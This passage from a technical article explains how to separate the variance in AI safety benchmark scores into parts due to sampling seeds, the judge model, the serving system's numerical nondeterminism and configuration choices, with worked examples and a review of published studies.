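Evaluators can partly separate the judge's effect from the model's even without seeds, because the judge acts last. Suppose a model gives a borderline response to an item 40% of the time and a clearly safe one otherwise. The judge labels borderline responses harmful half the time and safe ones never. The harmful-response rate is 20%, and the variance of a label is 0.16. Judging each stored response several times shows that the judge's draws cause an average variance of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 62.5% of the total. The other 37.5% is the main effect of the model's draws. Splitting the 62.5% further, into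 the judge's main effect and its interaction with the model's draws, requires controlling the judge's seed.

Separate streams also prevent a common failure of shared seeds. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure in simulated epidemics, which usually draw all their random numbers from one generator. If a vaccine prevents one infection, the simulation no longer needs a random number for the length of that illness. Every later number then goes to a different decision than in the simulation without the vaccine, so the two simulations soon have little in common despite sharing a seed.

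Their remedy gives every type of decision a named stream and every simulated person a fixed place in it, and resets the streams at each time step. They tested it on a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. When the programme reached 10% of mothers, estimating its effect on maternal deaths with the same precision took 38 times fewer simulations with aligned streams than with a single shared stream. At 90% coverage, it took only three times fewer, because the programme then made the simulations differ more.

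### How the split depends on the coupling

Even with separate streams, the seed's main effect depends on the coupling, which is the rule each configuration uses to turn a random number into an outcome. Kouye and colleagues prove that the factors' first-order indices and the seed's total index are the same for every way of simulating a given random system. The seed's main effect and the factors' total indices generally vary with the simulation method. The researchers compared three exact algorithms on a model of SARS-CoV-2 in a population of 2,005. The seed's share of the variance in the epidemic's duration was the same under all three, but interactions between the seed and the disease parameters were stronger under an algorithm that, like the rebuilt chemical simulator, uses a separate Poisson process for each type of event.

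For the two prompts with harmful-response rates of 10% and 20%, the total variance of a single response's label is 0.1275. The prompt contributes 0.0025, and the seed, with its interactions, contributes 0.125. Averaging the two labels for each seed and taking the variance of those averages gives the seed's main effect.

Suppose first that the seed gives one number between 0 and 1, and that both prompts lead to harmful responses on low numbers. Below 0.10, both responses are harmful and their average is 1. Between 0.10 and 0.20, only the second prompt gives a harmful response and the average is 0.5. Above 0.20, it is 0. The mean is 0.15, so the variance is

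0.10 × 1² + 0.10 × 0.5² − 0.15² = 0.1025

which is 80% of 0.1275. The interaction is what remains of the seed's 0.125, namely 0.0225, or 18%.

Now suppose that the first prompt leads to a harmful response when the draw is below 0.10, and the second when it is above 0.80. The two responses are never harmful together, so their average is 0.5 on 30% of draws and 0 on the rest. The variance of this average is 0.30 × 0.5² − 0.15² = 0.0525, or 41% of the total variance. The prompt accounts for 2%, which leaves 57% for the interaction.

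Finally, suppose that each seed supplies an independent number to each prompt. Both responses are harmful on 2% of seeds, and exactly one is harmful on 26%. The variance of the seed means is 0.02 × 1² + 0.26 × 0.5² − 0.15² = 0.0625, so the seed's main effect and its interaction with the prompt each account for 49% of the total variance.

| Coupling | Seed's main effect | Interaction | Seed share | Prompt's total index | Variance of the difference between the two labels |
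|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful on low draws | 80% | 18% | 98% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Independent draws | 49% | 49% | 98% | 51% | 0.25 |
| One on low draws, one on high | 41% | 57% | 98% | 59% | 0.29 |

The main effect lies between 41% and 80% under any coupling, because the two responses can both be harmful on between 0% and 10% of draws. Data from ordinary repeats fit every value in that range equally well. The prompt's total index also varies with the coupling, from 20% to 59%, even though the model and prompts stay the same. A published main effect or total index that involves the seed therefore cannot be interpreted without a description of the coupling.

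The main effect is still useful for planning comparisons. *Cord* (2026), a paper on text generation with diffusion models, proves that sharing random numbers between two independently chosen configurations reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by twice the variance of the seed's main effect. This reduction is never negative, but it is an average that includes cases where the same configuration is chosen twice and the difference is zero. For two particular prompts, sharing can increase the variance, as in the table's last row, where it rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

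### Coupling the draws of a language model

The simplest way to choose a token, used in the shed example, is by inverse cumulative probability, where each token has an interval between 0 and 1. The position of each interval depends on the order of the vocabulary, so changing the prompt can switch the chosen token arbitrarily. Suppose "I", "Sorry" and "First" have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% under one prompt, and 10%, 55% and 35% under another. A draw of 0.68 gives "Sorry" under the first prompt, where its interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70. Under the second prompt, that interval runs from 0.10 to 0.65, so the same draw gives "First", even though the probability of "Sorry" rose proportionally more than that of "First".

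The Gumbel-max rule avoids this. For every token t in the vocabulary, the software draws a separate random number u(t) between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of

log p(t) + G(t), where G(t) = −log(−log u(t))

G(t) has a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with probability exactly p(t). "Sorry" is chosen over "First" when log p(Sorry) + G(Sorry) is larger than log p(First) + G(First). If "Sorry" was chosen and a new prompt raises its probability relative to every other token, it will be chosen again as long as the Gumbel numbers stay the same. This property is called counterfactual stability. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already works this way.

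Even the Gumbel-max rule matches answers by token rather than by meaning. Suppose two prompts each ask for a one-letter answer, A or B, and A is the harmful answer in both. Sharing random numbers then produces the first row of the table, with a main effect of 80%. If the second prompt swaps the options so that B is harmful, the same random numbers produce the last row, with a main effect of 41%. Both token-selection rules give this result. An evaluator who varies option order as a factor would therefore find a large interaction with the seed that only reflects how the answers are labelled.

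Differences in response length cause a further problem. Suppose the first item's response has 80 tokens under one prompt and 95 under the other. If each token uses one random number and the whole run draws from a single stream, the second item starts at number 81 in one run and 96 in the other. Following Klein and colleagues, the evaluator can avoid this by giving each item its own stream, with separate streams for the model and the judge.

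But named streams cannot realign two responses once they have diverged. In an epidemic simulation, both versions include whether a certain person becomes infected today. After two responses differ by a few words, however, the 30th random number may choose a verb in one and a comma in the other. For long responses under very different prompts, the split will probably move towards that of independent draws. Coupling should work best when the prompts are similar, or when the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses. It requires control of the sampler and seeds that reliably reproduce responses, which evaluators of hosted models may not have.

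### Coupled comparisons of models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied the Gumbel-max coupling to different models answering the same prompt. Their starting point is an evaluator who unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model. With independent draws, the copies will give different answers to some questions, and it may take many responses to establish that they are equally good. With shared draws, every pair of answers is identical. For models that are not identical,

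variance of the difference (independent) = variance of the difference (coupled) + 2 × covariance of the coupled scores

so coupling helps whenever shared draws tend to make both models succeed or fail together. The average difference is the same either way. They prove that the covariance is positive if both models choose between the same two one-token answers, and also for larger sets of one-token answers if the models are similar enough.

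The experiments used three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU ten times with different seeds. On college computer science, estimating the score difference between the two smallest models to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with coupling. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling made no difference. The method needs no extra computation, but the models must share a vocabulary, as configurations of a single model do.

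Corvelo Benz and colleagues also studied pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees responses from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Here coupling can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited data. They construct an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has two possible answers, one better than the other. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over prompts and opponents.

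| | Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent draws and first with coupled draws. The win rates fall because coupling turns many wins and losses into ties. Suppose one model gives the better answer with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. With independent draws, the stronger model wins p(1 − q) of comparisons and the weaker model wins q(1 − p). With coupled draws, the stronger model wins p − q and the weaker model never wins.

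In an experiment with 500 questions from real chatbot users and GPT-4o as the judge, the change was smaller. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter model and its lightly compressed version had win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate. With coupling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model alone ranked first. The order of the other four models stayed the same.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues take these results as a sign that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may come from the randomness of generation. But their three-model example is better evidence against win rates that ignore losses. Subtracting losses from wins gives p − q for the stronger model whether or not the draws are coupled, so the ranking is the same either way, with Model 1 first, Model 3 second and Model 2 third. Their average chances of giving the better answer follow the same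 order, at 70%, 69.5% and 69%.

If responses can have more than two levels of quality, even wins minus losses can depend on the coupling. Suppose models A and B each give poor, fair and good responses a third of the time. If the coupling pairs A's fair responses with B's poor ones, A's good with B's fair, and A's poor with B's good, A wins two comparisons out of three, although the models are equally good. With independent draws, they would win equally often. Independent draws also match ordinary use, since two users of different products do not share random numbers. They are therefore the safer default for pairwise rankings, while coupling is useful for studying how two models behave under the same draws.

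Most safety benchmarks avoid the problem because they report the average rate of harmful responses. The long-run difference between two such rates is the same under every coupling, so an evaluator can reuse the same seeds for both configurations to make the comparison more precise without changing what it measures.

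## When the same seed gives different outputs

Two configurations can share random draws only if a seed produces the same response every time. A simulation on the analyst's own computer normally meets this condition, but a hosted language model often does not. It runs on a server that processes many users' requests together, and the same prompt, settings and seed can give different responses depending on what else the server is processing. The score then depends on a third input:

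Y = f(X, seed, h)

Here h is the state of the serving system, meaning everything about its hardware, software and traffic that affects the computation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula that separates the deployment, which includes the serving software and the type and number of chips, from the batch state, which includes the other requests in progress and how much of the prompt the server has already cached. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can fix the deployment and, with some effort, the batch state, but those who use a hosted model usually control neither.

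### From rounding to a different response

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again, because each small number is less than half the gap.

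A language model computes long sums of this kind at every layer. The programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, can save time by splitting a long sum into parts, adding up the parts in parallel and then combining the results. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The same request can therefore get slightly different raw token scores in batches of different sizes.

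A small difference in token probabilities usually doesn't change the output, because one token is far more likely than the others. It matters when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one system. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" on the first system and "have" on the second.

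Gond and colleagues ran the same 350 requests twice on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, first one at a time and then on a server that batched them as they arrived. The two versions of a response typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common, because each later token depends on the ones before it.

The same seed can give different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained in an influential account in September 2025. If the batch is the same, the result is the same. This variation also occurs on other types of processor. Many engineers had blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's reply that the usual computation contains no additions whose order depends on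 which thread finishes first.

The company's remedy was batch invariance, meaning that a request's result does not depend on the rest of its batch. According to the forum summary *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company got 80 different completions of one prompt at temperature zero with ordinary kernels, but only one with batch-invariant kernels. Suiche reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that the 80 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens.

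### How far scores move at temperature zero

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with greedy decoding on 12 systems, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They did this in BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format, with finer steps) and 32-bit FP32. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on two mathematics tests across the 12 systems.

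| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so if every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. For the first model, greedy decoding in BF16 was about as unstable as that, although a standard deviation estimated from 12 scores could easily be off by a third. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so there were many points at which a small difference could change a token. On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's responses diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

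The effect is much smaller on a long test with short answers. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, varying only the server load across three levels. The response text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Each model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, partly because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

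Both studies measured correctness rather than harmfulness. A safety label that depends on the first few words of a refusal will probably be more stable than the AIME scores. Labels for long transcripts from reasoning models or agents may be just as unstable as those scores.

### Which tokens are sensitive

When two tokens compete, a shift of δ in the gap between their raw scores changes the probability p of either token by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.1 changes p by about 2.5 percentage points when p is 50%, but by only about 0.1 points when p is 99%.

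Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these changes in four open models, on three types of Nvidia chip and one Huawei chip. They put ten test questions into batches with other questions, ran each case 50 times in BF16, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every probability level, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. About 90% of the probabilities for the ten likeliest tokens changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% changed by as much as 5%.

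The pattern was similar for all the models and chips, and for versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In Fu and colleagues' single-chip tests, the variation grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, but they compared systems with different numbers of GPUs.

Changes in h should therefore have almost no effect on a request that the model refuses with near certainty, and more effect on a borderline request. Borderline requests also have the most sampling noise, so the two kinds of variation tend to affect the same items.

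### Numerical effects and random draws

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so any difference between two greedy runs of the same configuration must come from h. At higher temperatures, both h and the random draws affect the output. Suppose a change in h moves the boundary between "Sorry" and "First" in the shed example from 0.88 to 0.87. Greedy decoding would still choose "Sorry", but the 1% of draws that fall between 0.87 and 0.88 would now give "First". If 50 tokens in a response each have a 1% chance of changing, about 40% of responses will change.

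The batch can also affect sampling. Gond and colleagues note that PyTorch's standard sampling function does not give reproducible draws when a server batches requests. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has a replacement that derives Gumbel noise from the seed, so that the same raw scores and seed always give the same token. But Xin and colleagues found that, even in SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded responses changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. The responses stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

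### Which indices survive

The calculation behind the seed share can still work when variance between repeats comes from sources other than the seed. If every run draws a fresh seed and an independent h, and neither depends on the configuration, the pair (seed, h) can replace the seed in the calculation. Repeats still estimate the average variance within a configuration, and dividing it by Var(Y) gives a combined stochastic share. The factors' first-order indices also remain valid, because they use averages over all the randomness.

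Splitting the combined share between seed and server is harder, because the part attributed to the seed depends on the server as well as on the model. Suppose a response is harmful with probability 0.10 in every server state, so the variance of its label is 0.09. Suppose also that 30% of pairs of repeats with the same seed diverge early enough to have independent labels, and the rest get the same label. The server then accounts for 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 of the variance, and the seed for the other 0.063. The seed would account for all 0.09 on a perfectly reproducible server, and for none of it on a server where every pair diverged immediately. The combined share is the same in all three cases.

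The original seed decomposition assumes repeatability, meaning that the same configuration and seed give the same score. In the crossed design with 12 configurations and four shared seeds, the remainder of 2 was the interaction between seed and configuration. If the server's contribution, h, also varies, the remainder includes its variance, so a server variance of 1 would leave only 1 for the interaction. The seed's main effect can still be estimated, because the calculation subtracts the whole remainder. Total indices measured with a fixed seed are also wrong, because a parser that has no effect on the score would get a total index equal to the server's share.

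The factors' own indices are valid only if h is independent of the configuration. Suppose two prompts have harmful-response rates of 10% and 20%, and a busy server adds one percentage point to either rate. If the evaluator runs the first prompt at quiet times and the second at busy times, the scores are 10% and 21%, and the prompt appears to contribute a variance of 30.25 instead of 25. Running the configurations in random order prevents this, but it doesn't help if the configuration changes h. For example, a long system prompt might change h by leaving room for fewer requests in a batch. The index then describes the prompt on that server and may not apply elsewhere.

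Runs that share a server may also be correlated, which makes the estimated stochastic share too small. In the worked example, noise and configuration each had a variance of 4. Suppose 1 unit of the noise variance comes from a server state that lasts for a whole session, and the evaluator completes all four runs of a configuration in one session. The spread between those runs then reflects a noise variance of only 3. The evaluator would attribute the remaining unit to the configuration, raising its estimated variance to 5 and lowering the stochastic share from 50% to 37.5%. Spreading each configuration's repeats over several sessions avoids this error. Estimating noise from individual labels has a similar weakness, because all the items in a run may share a server state.

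Finally, the model must stay the same throughout the study. If the provider replaces it halfway through, f changes and no index describes either version. Running the configurations in random order only makes the change look like noise instead of a configuration effect. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update on November 24 to the model behind the name "chat-latest" and says that more will follow regularly. An evaluator should therefore request a fixed, dated version where one exists, and repeat the first configuration at the end of the study to check whether the model has changed.

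The numerical configuration of a provider's servers can change even when the model version stays fixed. OpenAI (2023) said its configuration might change a few times a year, and introduced a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response that changes when the configuration does. Even with the same seed, settings and fingerprint, OpenAI promised only that outputs would be mostly identical.

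### A design with repeats inside each seed

To measure h separately, the evaluator has to run the same configuration with the same seed more than once. The variance then has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(E[Y | X, seed] | X)] + E[Var(Y | X, seed)]

The last term is the average variance between runs with the same configuration and seed. It is the numerator of the total index of h and includes any interactions between h and the other inputs. The middle term is the additional variance between seeds.

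Suppose the evaluator uses 12 configurations with four fresh seeds each and runs every seed twice, for a total of 96 runs.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between configurations | 429 | 11 | 39 | Server + 2 × seed + 8 × configuration variance |
| Between seeds, same configuration | 252 | 36 | 7 | Server + 2 × seed variance |
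| Between repeats, same seed | 48 | 48 | 1 | Server variance |

The server variance is 1 (12.5% of the total), the seed variance is (7 − 1)/2 = 3 (37.5%), and the configuration variance is (39 − 7)/8 = 4 (50%). Server and seed variance together give a stochastic share of 50%, the same as when the evaluator ran only fresh seeds.

A smaller version repeats one seed in each configuration, which adds 12 runs to the original 48. If the server's effects are normally distributed and the estimate is again 1, the 95% interval for the server variance is about 0.5 to 2.7. That is precise enough to show whether h is a small or large part of the noise. An evaluator who also wants to separate the seed's main effect from its interactions can use the same four seeds in every configuration and run each combination twice.

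The repeats have to cover the range of server states that the evaluator wants to describe. Two identical requests sent back to back to an idle server may run under identical conditions, which would make h appear to have no effect. Evaluators using a hosted service should spread the repeats over different times of day. Those running their own machines can vary the load deliberately, as Xin and colleagues did.

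Yuan and colleagues' second experiment shows why the seed and the server need separate estimates. They ran AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, averaged 16 runs on each of six systems, and took the standard deviation of the six averages. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. They attribute most of this spread to limited precision. But an average of 16 runs still contains sampling noise, and with 64 runs per system the spread was smaller in BF16 (0.37 points) than in FP32 (0.74). They attribute this reversal to the small test and to sampling, which could also account for much of the spread at 16 runs. Subtracting one-sixteenth of the variance between runs on the same system from the variance of the six averages would have given a better estimate of the system's effect.

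### What providers let evaluators control

The nested design requires a seed that the provider accepts, but this control is disappearing from the main commercial services. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, in a 2026 version that lists models up to GPT-5.4, marks the seed parameter as deprecated. OpenAI makes only a best effort to return the same output for the same seed, and its reasoning models may not support every parameter. A user of its newer Responses interface reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the interface has no seed setting.

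Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, describes its seed setting as a preview with the same best-effort promise. It warns that a higher limit on response length generally makes responses less reproducible, which makes sense if each token is another chance to diverge. A 2025 Microsoft list of supported models includes none newer than GPT-4o.

Anthropic's recent models restrict temperature. According to LiteLLM, a software library that connects to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Trying to disable the model's reasoning mode also returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An evaluator therefore cannot use greedy decoding on this model to measure h alone.

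An intermediary can handle the same setting differently. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

A setting that the service ignores is worse for a sensitivity analysis than one it rejects. An evaluator who tried to vary the temperature from 0 to 1 would get a full set of scores, all produced at the default temperature. The estimated sensitivity index for temperature would be about zero, and the evaluator might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. A quick check is to send one open-ended prompt 20 times at the lowest setting and 20 times at the highest. If the responses are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

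Hydari and Iqbal add that even when a managed service accepts a seed, the seed usually cannot remove variation from the serving system. For most hosted models, an evaluator can therefore measure how much score variation comes from sampling and the serving system together, but not how much comes from each.

### Making responses reproducible

Evaluators who run an open model themselves have more options. The simplest is to process one request at a time on a fixed machine, which keeps the batch size constant but wastes most of the machine's capacity.

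Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the serving programs SGLang and vLLM, and the company DeepSeek, have all added batch-invariant modes to production software. These kernels are slower because they give up the shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one.

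Newer systems are designed to keep the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the software picks a different kernel for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the batch shape constant, so the standard kernels always add numbers in the same order.

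Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't guarantee identical output. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 removed nearly all divergence but doubled memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses still diverged.

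Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 corrects differences after they occur, in a procedure known as decode-verify-rollback:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way.
2. It runs the model over them again in a batch of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass and discards the rest.
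4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass and continues from there.

*MarginGate* (2026) proposes to save work by checking only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied.

| Method | Measured cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant mode in SGLang | 24% to 36% lower throughput (Gond and colleagues); 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token (Xin and colleagues) | Built in |
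| Batch-invariant mode in vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token (Xin and colleagues) | Built in |
| Fixed kernel choices (Detent) | 1.01 to 1.22 times the time per token | Research code for SGLang and vLLM |
| Fixed batch shape (*BlockLock*) | 5% to 7% more time | Research system, tested in vLLM |
| 32-bit calculation with 16-bit storage (LayerCast) | More computation than BF16; 34% less memory than FP32 | Patch for vLLM |
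| Decode-verify-rollback (LLM-42) | Up to 11% of tokens computed again, plus the checks | Research version of SGLang |

The highest figures for the built-in modes come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the software could process them. When Xin and colleagues matched the load to what each system could handle, the built-in modes still took 2 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they tested. LLM-42 is most attractive on a shared server where only a few requests need reproducible output. In an evaluation, every request may need it, and Xin and colleagues measured response times about four to five times Detent's in that case.

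Detent's outputs are reproducible only within one deployment, and matching them across different numbers of GPUs requires additional kernels. Some 8-bit formats scale numbers according to the largest value in the whole batch, so another user's request can affect a response even if the order of addition is fixed.

A deterministic mode holds h at a single value, which restores Y = f(X, seed) for one deployment and lets an evaluator isolate the seed's share of the variation. On any one of Yuan and colleagues' 12 systems, repeated greedy runs in this mode would all produce the same score, even if the score on another system were several points higher or lower.

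## What published decompositions of safety benchmarks found

Six published studies indicate roughly how large these sources of spread are in practice. Five cover safety or related topics such as bias and truthfulness, and one covers reasoning. They report flip rates, mixed models or analyses of variance. None computes Sobol indices with an explicit seed, so readers have to work out the seed's share from the published figures, where that is possible.

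### How often labels change between seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 70,080 responses. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the percentage of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

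| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The flips at temperature zero can come only from the serving system or the judge. Larsen partly separated the two by looking for requests with five identical greedy responses, where any difference in labels must come from the judge. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels for one of the 643 such requests with Llama and nine of the 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips.

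The true number is probably higher, because the check misses judge noise on responses that differ. Over all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to the two responses in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. Larsen also reports the average share of responses that carry the most common label for their request. These averages and the flip rates imply that about 3% of pairs of greedy responses from Llama and 5% of those from Qwen 2.5 got different labels. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all responses, it would cause about a sixth of this disagreement for Llama and about three quarters for Qwen 2.5. These shares are rough estimates, since requests that always get the same response may be unusually easy or hard to judge. Larsen could not run the check on the other two models.

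### Why a flip rate is not a variance share

A flip rate rises with the number of seeds. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful response has a 23% chance of a flip among five responses and a 64% chance among 20, although its noise variance is the same. A four-to-one split also counts the same as a three-to-two split, and a flip rate doesn't show how large the noise is relative to other sources of variance.

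Two models with the same flip rate can therefore have very different seed shares. Suppose the first model has a 5% chance of responding harmfully to each request, while the second has a 50% chance on 24% of requests and no chance on the others. With five seeds, both have a flip rate of about 23%. But sampling noise accounts for all of the variance in the first model's labels and only 57% in the second's. The remaining 43% comes from differences between requests.

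The flip rate also depends on the number of possible labels. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, it averaged 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as harmful, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe.

Larsen also measured how often a single response from Llama agreed with the majority label of all five, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority. Even if each response were equally likely to receive either of two labels, a single response would agree with the majority 69% of the time.

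Sampling noise affects a benchmark score much less than it affects individual labels. At temperature 1, about 12% to 13% of pairs of responses from Llama 3.1 8B to the same request got different labels. If requests are independent, the refusal rate over all 876 requests has a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.9 percentage points. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 that both judges labeled, Llama 3.1 70B counted 87.0% as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 80.4%.

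If each judge is used half the time, the 6.6-point gap between them contributes a variance of about 10.9 squared points, compared with at most 0.8 from noise. The seed would then account for no more than about 7% of the variance in the refusal rate. This calculation assumes that the gap, which pools two models and four temperatures, also applies to Llama at temperature 1.

### How much comes from the judge

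Messing directly compared judge effects with repeat noise on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The study used 36 AILuminate prompts and responses from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Dropping three responses left 141 items, each a prompt with one fixed response. Three judge models rated each item, with up to five versions of the judging instructions and eight repeats. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so most of the variation came from a small number of borderline responses.

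Messing fitted a mixed model and then calculated the variance of the average rating over all items. The calculation divides judge variance by the number of judges, but divides repeat noise by the product of the numbers of items, instructions, judges and repeats. As a result, repeat noise contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, even though it is large for a single item.

The published shares appear to describe the full design, with three judges, five instructions and eight repeats. If so, undoing the averaging converts them to shares for a simpler design. The last column of the table shows the results for one judge, one set of instructions and one verdict per item, with repeat noise at its upper limit.

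| Source | Published share | Number averaged over, besides items | Rough share with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 3 | 28% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | 1 | 5% |
| Item-judge interaction | 16.7% | 3 | 11% |
| Instruction-judge interaction | 12.4% | 15 | 40% |
| Repeat noise | Under 0.5% | 120 | Up to 13% |

The conversion is an inference, but it fits Messing's projections. It implies that using three judges and three sets of instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half. Messing projects a 49% cut, at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. On the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9%. If the published shares also average over several temperatures, the limit on repeat noise in the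 last column would be higher than 13%.

In the simpler design, the largest source of variation is therefore the interaction between judge and instructions. Changing the instructions makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the average effect across all judges is close to zero, but a score from a single judge would still change.

The noise measured in this study comes only from the judges. Each item contains one fixed response, so the analysis can't measure how the tested model's answer would vary with another seed, and that variation is counted in the differences between items. The three judges are general-purpose language models, not the benchmark's own evaluator. Version 1.0 of AILuminate used a group of judges, and versions since 1.2 use a deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained.

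Messing discloses working as a contractor for MLCommons, the benchmark's maker, which funded the author's salary for the work. Messing also reports financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Taiwan Semiconductor, and has accepted a position at Google DeepMind. The finding that judges matter most did not depend on any single judge. The three terms that involve the judge made up 73% of the variance with all three judges, and between 68% and 83% with any one judge left out.

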